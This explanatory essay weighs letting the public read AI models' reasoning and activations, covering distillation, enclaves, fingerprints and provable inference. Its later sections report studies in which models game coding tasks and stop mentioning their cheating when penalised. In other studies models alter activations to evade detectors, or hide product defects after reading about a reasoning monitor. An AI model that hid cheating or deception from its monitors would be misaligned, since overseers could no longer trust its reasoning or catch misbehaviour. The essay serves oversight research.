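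Distillation means training one model on the outputs or written reasoning of a stronger one, and it can take little material. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

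If 5,000 volunteers each read one complete chain of thought, they would together see as many examples as that project took from o1. A competitor could easily collect them by paying some of the volunteers to save what they saw, or by opening enough accounts of its own. Neuron labels would be far less useful to a competitor, because knowing that a neuron responds to Texan cities does little to help another model reason.

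Three US security agencies say that Chinese companies are already distilling American models on a large scale. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from these models over millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around regional restrictions and spread their requests over many accounts to avoid detection. The agencies list the extraction of chains of thought among the more advanced tactics.

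China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence.

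Some details in the advisory look wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

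It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

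The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, which would undermine public annotation. A volunteer who read unusually fast might look like a competitor's scraper, and if the company then altered the reasoning it showed her, she would be checking text that the model never wrote. A developer would have to promise to openly block annotators it suspects instead of misleading them.

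### Why companies hide reasoning

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage, and a wish to keep the raw text useful for monitoring. OpenAI wanted to avoid training the reasoning to sound acceptable, and it didn't want users to see the unpolished result.

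Other companies at first let users read their models' reasoning. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and showed users all of its reasoning. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, except for passages it considered potentially harmful. In May, Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4, and Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. OpenAI, by contrast, released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and anyone who runs them can read everything they write.

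For their closed models, the big American companies now treat raw reasoning as something for insiders and invited inspectors such as METR and Transluce.

Summaries don't prevent distillation. The Shanghai researchers trained on o1's answers even though OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore weakens outside oversight while only partly protecting against copying.

A model's reasoning can also contain dangerous information. A model asked for a poison recipe might refuse, but only after working out which substance the user had in mind and how it is made. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it told developers not to show the raw reasoning directly to their users, partly because the reasoning could contain harmful content or information that the model had been told to leave out of its answer.

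Software can remove the most hazardous passages before volunteers see the rest, much of which would be no more dangerous than a library book. But passages about weapons or break-ins are also the ones monitors would most want to check, and specialists with permission to handle such material are better suited to reading them than the public is. Showing outsiders which internals a safeguard depends on could also help someone get around it.

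### Keeping a secret among ten thousand people

Companies that hire people to train and grade AI models have already exposed their clients' material. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents included confidential material about work for Google, Meta and xAI. Scale AI had chosen the sharing settings to make work easier for a large, changing group of contractors. In the spring of 2026 Mercor, which recruits experts to train models, confirmed a security incident linked to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that many AI companies use.

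Both cases show that a labelling project has to secure the instructions, test questions and screenshots that accompany the work, as well as its annotators' promises. Neither case involved a model's activations, and neither began with a dishonest annotator.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking something in a year. With six inspectors, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.6%. With ten thousand volunteers, a leak would be almost certain, and about ten people would leak something in a typical year. Even if each volunteer were a hundred times less likely to leak, the chance of at least one leak would still be about 10%.

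Public annotation makes this calculation almost irrelevant, because unvetted volunteers may include a competitor's staff from the first day. A developer should therefore treat anything it shows them as published.

### Showing some of it

The easiest way to avoid giving anything away is to show only open-weight models running on public text. Their internals are already public, so a labelling project adds little risk. But people would learn little from it about the closed models that worry them most.

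A developer could instead run its closed model on invented prompts. This protects users, but the model's reasoning is still worth copying. Volunteers might also end up studying how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, rather than its usual behaviour, since Claude seems to suspect a test far more often on benchmark problems than in ordinary conversations.

Delaying publication works well for protecting a model's abilities, which lose their commercial value when competitors catch up. Competitors gain little from the year-old chain of thought of a model they have all overtaken. Delay does not protect a user whose medical history was in the prompt. It also rules out timely warnings, so it suits work such as mapping model internals and historical research.

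### Computing behind a seal

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used an enclave to let outsiders test a Gemini model without seeing its weights or revealing their prompts to Google.

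*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reports that Google couldn't see the responses from its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. OpenMined had tried something similar with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute in 2024, but only with GPT-2 and public data, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

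An enclave would prevent the host of a service like NDIF from seeing what critics are investigating. However, the pilot tested a model's answers and didn't involve reading activations. An enclave can protect the weights, but it can't stop a volunteer from photographing the chain of thought or anything else that appears on an annotator's screen.

An enclave is more useful if people send in programs and get back only limited results. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of computing, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain for outside tests that use more than a model's answers. The auditor supplies a test, the model's developer supplies the weights, and the auditor receives only the results they agreed on. With such a system, a volunteer could find out how often a particular neuron fires in a million conversations and get back a count, such as 412, without reading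 the conversations.

The operators would still have to check each program. If someone asked how often the neuron fired in conversations mentioning a rare disease and a certain village, an answer of 1 could identify a patient. Refusing to report small counts would help but would also hide rare behaviour.

Sealed computing can also be slow. Running a test on the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor, and 21.7 times as much as on the graphics processors normally used for AI. Google's pilot used enclaves that include graphics processors, which should avoid much of that extra cost.

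Protected hardware can also fail to keep data private. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of WhatsApp's system for running AI on private messages. An attacker could have given the protected machine a list of fake devices when it started up. The machine would then have let those devices read its memory, including users' messages, and its attestation would still have appeared valid. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the flaw. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI systems, points out that users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

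### Cutting a transcript into pieces

A project could also split each transcript among many annotators so that nobody sees enough to learn a secret. Suppose a hospital employee tells an AI agent, "Maria Keller's cancer records are made-up examples for staff training. Remove them before the audit at six." The agent writes in its reasoning, "I will delete the cancer records before the auditors arrive."

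An annotator who sees only the agent's sentence doesn't learn Maria Keller's name, so the split protects her if she turns out to be a real patient. But the annotator will probably report an attempt to destroy evidence, because the sentence that explains the deletion went to someone else. The annotator could just as easily make the opposite mistake, and take "I will delete the cancer records" for routine housekeeping when the employee had asked the agent to keep them.

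Checking answers by vote makes the secrecy weaker. Suppose a competitor controls 20% of the accounts, and the project cuts a transcript into ten fragments and assigns each one at random. If k people read each fragment, the competitor's chance of getting all ten is

(1 − 0.8ᵏ)¹⁰

Suppose a transcript is split into ten fragments and a competitor controls a fifth of the readers, who are assigned at random. With one reader per fragment, the competitor's chance of seeing the whole transcript is about one in ten million. With three readers per fragment it is still below 0.1%, but with nine it is about 24%, and the competitor would see between eight and nine fragments on average. Adding readers to correct honest mistakes therefore exposes more of the transcript.

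Splitting text into fragments protects the text much better than it protects the activations, because a model computes the activations on each token using all the tokens before it. The activations on "arrive" in the agent's sentence can therefore carry information about Maria Keller, and a plain-English description of them might mention her by name.

A compromise is to show the public fragments and a vetted inspector the full transcript. Volunteers would flag sentences, and the inspector would read the instruction and dismiss the false alarm about the hospital. Fewer people would see the secrets, but the inspector would have to do all the judging, and volunteers couldn't tell whether she had dismissed a real case.

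### Which model is on display

Even a complete and accurate display of a model's internals is of little use if it comes from the wrong model. A company could let volunteers study a well-behaved version while its customers use another. This could happen by accident, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, ran into this problem when SpaceXAI asked for help with publishing the system that recommends posts in X's "For You" feed. Releasing the weights in use could have helped fraudsters, and it wouldn't even have established which system had been released. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that outsiders reading a safety report can't confirm that the company tested the system they are using, or that a published transcript is complete. Tang proposes three steps:

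1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of every version it puts into use.
2. It runs its safety tests in a sealed environment, which keeps complete transcripts, fingerprints of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places a copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it, for instance once public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing one number in the weights would change the code completely, and finding a different model with the same code is practically impossible. When the model comes out of escrow, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. They can also rerun the old tests, if the developer has set up the model to always give the same output for the same input. Software makers already use hashes to show that all copies of a program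 are identical. Such checks might have exposed the xz backdoor sooner, since the packages people downloaded differed from the public code.

Under the proposal, volunteer annotators could eventually prove that a company had shown them a substitute. A developer that expects this has a good reason not to use one. But the proof might arrive years later, and until then nobody outside the company can check the hash, because only the company has the file. Someone also has to decide when public models have overtaken the old one, and a developer could delay that decision. The hash would need to cover any hidden instructions and filters as well as the weights, since those also affect what customers get.

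Cryptography could provide an earlier check, because a zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. These proofs would also expose a reseller that secretly used a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered the text on its way to the user.

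Generating proofs with the FlashProve prototype has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving every answer would be impractical, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 10% to the cost of running the model. If a company used a substitute model for 1% of its answers, proofs of 1,000 randomly chosen answers would almost certainly expose it, as long as an outsider picked the answers after the model had produced them.

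A proof of this kind would show that a particular model produced an answer. A public scheme would also need proof that the displayed activations came from the same calculation, and someone independent would still have to choose which activations to display.

### What could be shown to whom

| What people see | Task | Main risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on an open-weight model | Mapping | Very little, since the model is already public | Use public text |
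| An open-weight model's activations and reasoning on invented prompts | Mapping, or practice for watching | Some dangerous content | Software that removes hazardous passages |
| Labels on a closed model | Mapping | Hints about safeguards | Review before release, and a published fingerprint |
| A closed model's activations on invented prompts | Mapping | Knowledge of safeguards | Sealed environment that returns only agreed results |
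| A closed model's full reasoning on invented prompts | Practice for watching | Distillation and dangerous content | Small samples and delayed release |
| Stored user conversations, or activations from them | Watching after the event | Private text, which activations can reveal even without the words | Consent, with vetted inspectors for full transcripts and only large counts for the public |
| Live user sessions | Watching | All of the above, with no time to remove anything | Software and vetted staff only, with counts published later |

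## Whether public reading changes what the model reveals

Publishing a model's internals could make them less informative, even if nobody copies a secret or reads a private conversation. This could happen in three ways:

1. Developers tidy what the public will see.
2. Developers use annotators' flags as a training signal, and the model learns to avoid flags instead of misbehaviour.
3. Published labels and flags enter the text from which later models learn.

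Publication alone doesn't change what a model reveals, because a model's weights change only when somebody trains it. Volunteers can therefore map a released model without altering it. Monitoring is riskier because it produces flags, which the developer could use in training if it is still training the model or its successor.

### Why models write down what they shouldn't

Most of the worry concerns chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's intention to misbehave sometimes shows up there. Information passes through the model's layers in only one direction while it processes a token, which limits how many steps it can take before it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Hard tasks therefore require the model to write out some of its reasoning, much as people write down carried digits in long multiplication.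 Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but this is only a tendency that training could remove.

Developers also usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and ignore how it words its reasoning. The model would lose points for an answer that announced a plan to cheat, but not for a chain of thought containing "Let's hack", one of the examples that Korbak and colleagues give.

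### Reasoning that has to look good

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, does not recommend that developers publish the reasoning, because it wants them to be free of outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" it.

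Korbak and colleagues describe the same danger but don't take a side. Users who could see the reasoning could report problems, but companies might then train the reasoning to look safe to avoid lawsuits and bad press.

Suppose a chatbot writes in its reasoning that a user's business plan is idiotic, then politely suggests improvements. If a screenshot of the reasoning spreads, the company can hide such remarks from users or train the model to stop writing them. Hiding them doesn't change the model, and the company's own monitors can still read everything. Training could remove the evidence for everyone, including those monitors, so the Forum's argument depends on companies choosing to train.

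The best-known response so far has been to change what users see, as Anthropic and Google did when they switched to showing summaries of their models' reasoning. A company required to publish the reasoning unedited could not do this and might be more tempted to retrain the model.

The Forum's members also have a commercial reason to keep their models' reasoning private, since competitors could train their own models on it. The argument therefore needs careful checking, though Korbak and colleagues, who include academics and independent evaluators, share the concern.

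Vetted inspectors put less pressure on companies to remove alarming sentences, because they don't post screenshots. But a company that expected METR to count those sentences would have a similar motive to remove them.

To test whether publishing a model's reasoning leads the company to tidy it, an inspector could record every reward and penalty applied to that reasoning, starting before the company publishes any of it. New penalties on embarrassing language soon after publication would support the Forum's prediction. Comparing old and new models would give weaker evidence, because developers change many other things between versions.

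### When a flag becomes a penalty

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had GPT-4o read a stronger reasoning model's chains of thought during coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could catch cheating far more effectively than looking only at the model's actions and answers. But they warned that a model penalised whenever the monitor flags its reasoning may keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

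Google later did this by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

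If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The run with the penalty was a single small one, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

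No member of the public was involved in Google's mistake. A developer could misuse flags from vetted inspectors or its own software in the same way. Publishing the flags adds the risk that anyone training an open-weight model could use them, even if the original developer promised not to.

Developers have to act on flags, or there is no point in collecting them. If volunteers report that an agent deletes tests it can't pass, the developer can change the task so that deleting tests no longer earns a reward. This is much safer than penalising the sentence in which the agent stated its plan. But Korbak and colleagues point out that even such repairs put some pressure on the reasoning over many training runs, because developers fix the loopholes that models mention in their reasoning and miss those that models exploit without mentioning.

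People who rate answers can cause a similar problem. A rater who has read the model's reasoning may mark down a good answer because of objectionable reasoning behind it, and the developer may then train the model on that rating. A public project could avoid this by having one group read the reasoning and another rate the answers.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning gives information about its answer. For each prompt x, the model produces n chains of thought, each followed by an answer. An answer o that followed the reasoning z scores

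(1 ÷ |o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log((1 ÷ n) × Σ p(o | x, zₖ))]

Here |o| is the answer's length in tokens, p(o | x, z) is the probability of that answer after its own reasoning, and the sum runs over all n chains of thought. Suppose there are four chains and the answer is the single token "Austin". If "Austin" has probability 0.9 after all four, the score is 0, because reading the reasoning doesn't help predict the answer. If it has probability 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A second rule discourages the model from giving old phrases new, private meanings.

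Anwar and colleagues tested a repair on a small Qwen model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. Before the repair, the model cheated 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward, the model cheated 26.6% of the time and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with few extra false alarms. This is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues do not yet know how well the gains survive further training. A developer would also have to notice the damage before repairing it.

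A fair test of public flags would extend Google's comparison. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same tasks, withholding the volunteers' flags from the first, using them to repair the tasks for the second, and using them to penalise the reasoning of the third. Hidden tests of the finished code would then show how often each copy cheated, whatever it had written in its reasoning. If only the third copy cheated more often without revealing it in its reasoning, public projects could allow developers to use flags to repair tasks but not to penalise reasoning, and inspectors could check whether developers complied.

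### What later models read

AI companies train their models partly on web text, which would include anything annotators published. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a case of this kind. The model's training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment in which a fictional chicken producer, Jones Foods, influenced an AI's training. The transcripts lacked the instructions explaining that setting. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes made up those instructions and reasoned that it should put Jones Foods' interests first. This happened mostly when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting or raised animal welfare.

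Anthropic largely trained the habit away and concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected Claude's behaviour more broadly, but it could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment. An annotation project that published its test cases could make them unreliable for later models in the same way.

Controlled experiments have found mixed effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in a series of scenarios.

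| Training text | Bad choices in scenarios related to the added documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of misbehaviour did modest harm, which didn't extend to the other scenarios. After the usual chat and safety training, the model given these stories made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. But Tice and colleagues also found that some ways of adding such stories did lasting harm. Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect. An annotation project could therefore publish such examples alongside its warnings, which would also give a fairer picture of the model.

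The added stories made up about 1% of the training text, or 5 billion tokens in the main stage. If volunteers published 100,000 flags of 200 tokens each, they would add 20 million tokens, so matching the experiment would take 250 times as many flags. But the Jones Foods transcripts show that a dataset in a distinctive format can affect a model without being a large share of its training text.

Those experiments tested how models behave, but annotators mainly need to know whether models become less open. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels studied this more directly. They trained eight models to hide product defects from customers, then gave one version of each model documents describing a monitor that read its reasoning. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning. In all eight models, the version that had read about the monitor deceived customers undetected more often than a version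 that had read more about hiding defects. For gpt-oss-120b, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of cases with a defect. The effect was much smaller on a harder task, writing a complete command to steal credentials, probably because the model needed its reasoning for the task.

Haskins and colleagues caution that their models read far more about monitoring than a model would in ordinary training, and that the results don't show that today's models are likely to do this. One commenter suggested that the models were just following an instruction not to share internal information with outsiders, though the monitor would miss the defect in either case. Anwar and colleagues repaired a reproduction of one of these models. The repaired model denied defects less often, and their monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the repair.

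On this evidence, labels such as "references to the city of Dallas" are fairly harmless. Descriptions of the monitoring itself are more worrying, and a public scheme would have to tell thousands of people what to look for. However, research papers and inspectors' reports already describe such monitors publicly. An AI agent that can search the web could also find the scheme's instructions during a task, without further training.

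Publishers can mark data that they want developers to leave out of training. Anthropic now adds canary strings to the transcripts it releases. These are distinctive codes that software can search for, so developers can drop any document containing one. They work only if developers filter for them, and a volunteer who quotes a flag on a forum will probably leave out the string.

Canary strings can also help measure the problem. If a later model can complete one of these long random codes from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text containing that code. To test whether the text did harm, researchers could train matched models with and without a project's published flags, in realistic amounts, and count silent misbehaviour in each. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. A test that needs less computing could add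 the flags only near the end of training, since they found that good examples added in the last 10% gave most of the benefit.

### Are activations harder to tidy?

A company can delete an embarrassing sentence from a displayed chain of thought, but removing an activation from the model changes its computation. The company also has less reason to try, because raw activations are numbers that are unlikely to embarrass it. The pressure returns when another model translates the activations into plain English. "Planning to mislead the grader" looks just as bad in a description as in a chain of thought, and a developer could alter the describing model to produce more flattering descriptions without changing the original model.

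Training can also change the activations themselves. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), models learned to alter their activations to evade detectors, even though the training gave them no access to the detectors' inner workings. They were less successful against detectors that combined signals from every token of the answer. This result is encouraging, but it may not hold for much larger models or much longer training, both of which the paper recommends testing.

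Activations may reveal more than a model's reasoning does, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues tried to predict from part of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be unsafe. A probe reading activations was right 69% to 74% of the time on three safety benchmarks, giving safe and unsafe cases equal weight. The better of two AI systems reading the text was right 64% to 68% of the time. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, and the model had never been trained to evade it.

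*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* studies both problems together by probing the activations of open models that have learned to hide their reasoning from a monitor. In all this work, software reads the activations. A volunteer could help choose the examples used to train a probe, but could not interpret the raw numbers.

### Would the public notice a model becoming harder to read?

Supporters of public reading can respond that if outsiders could read a company's models, they would notice when the reasoning became harder to follow, and the company would have to explain why. Without public access, the same decline could go unnoticed.

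In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it depart from the usual step-by-step reasoning. The news came from journalists, and people could object without having seen the model's internals. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its own chain of thought, a problem that went unnoticed at first because the test that revealed it didn't exist when the model came out. Across the eight models that Haskins and colleagues studied, this skill correlated strongly with success at hiding deception.

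Public readers would notice if a model's reasoning became gibberish or used familiar words in strange ways, but not if the model stopped writing a particular sentence. In Google's accidental experiment, they would have seen less talk of cheating and might have mistaken this for better behavior. To learn whether the model still cheated, they would need to see its solutions as well as its reasoning, and have some way to tell which solutions involved cheating.

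Regular published measurements would reveal both kinds of decline. Korbak and colleagues want developers to test how well monitors can use a model's reasoning and publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum agrees, though it doesn't recommend publishing the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of such tests. OpenAI has said that its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but may not stay that way.

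In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can take without writing anything readable. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that companies use only internally. Companies would also test whether they could train their models to misbehave without revealing it in the models' reasoning, and publish a policy on how they weigh performance against readability.

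Under this proposal, outside experts would see the unredacted test results, run their own experiments and report to the public, with trade secrets removed. They could check the reported depth by interviewing employees, without seeing the model's design. Redwood Research assigns these checks to experts, but it also wants companies to publish their method and apply it to open-weight models. Anyone with the right skills could then repeat the calculation on those models and check whether they get the figures the company reported.
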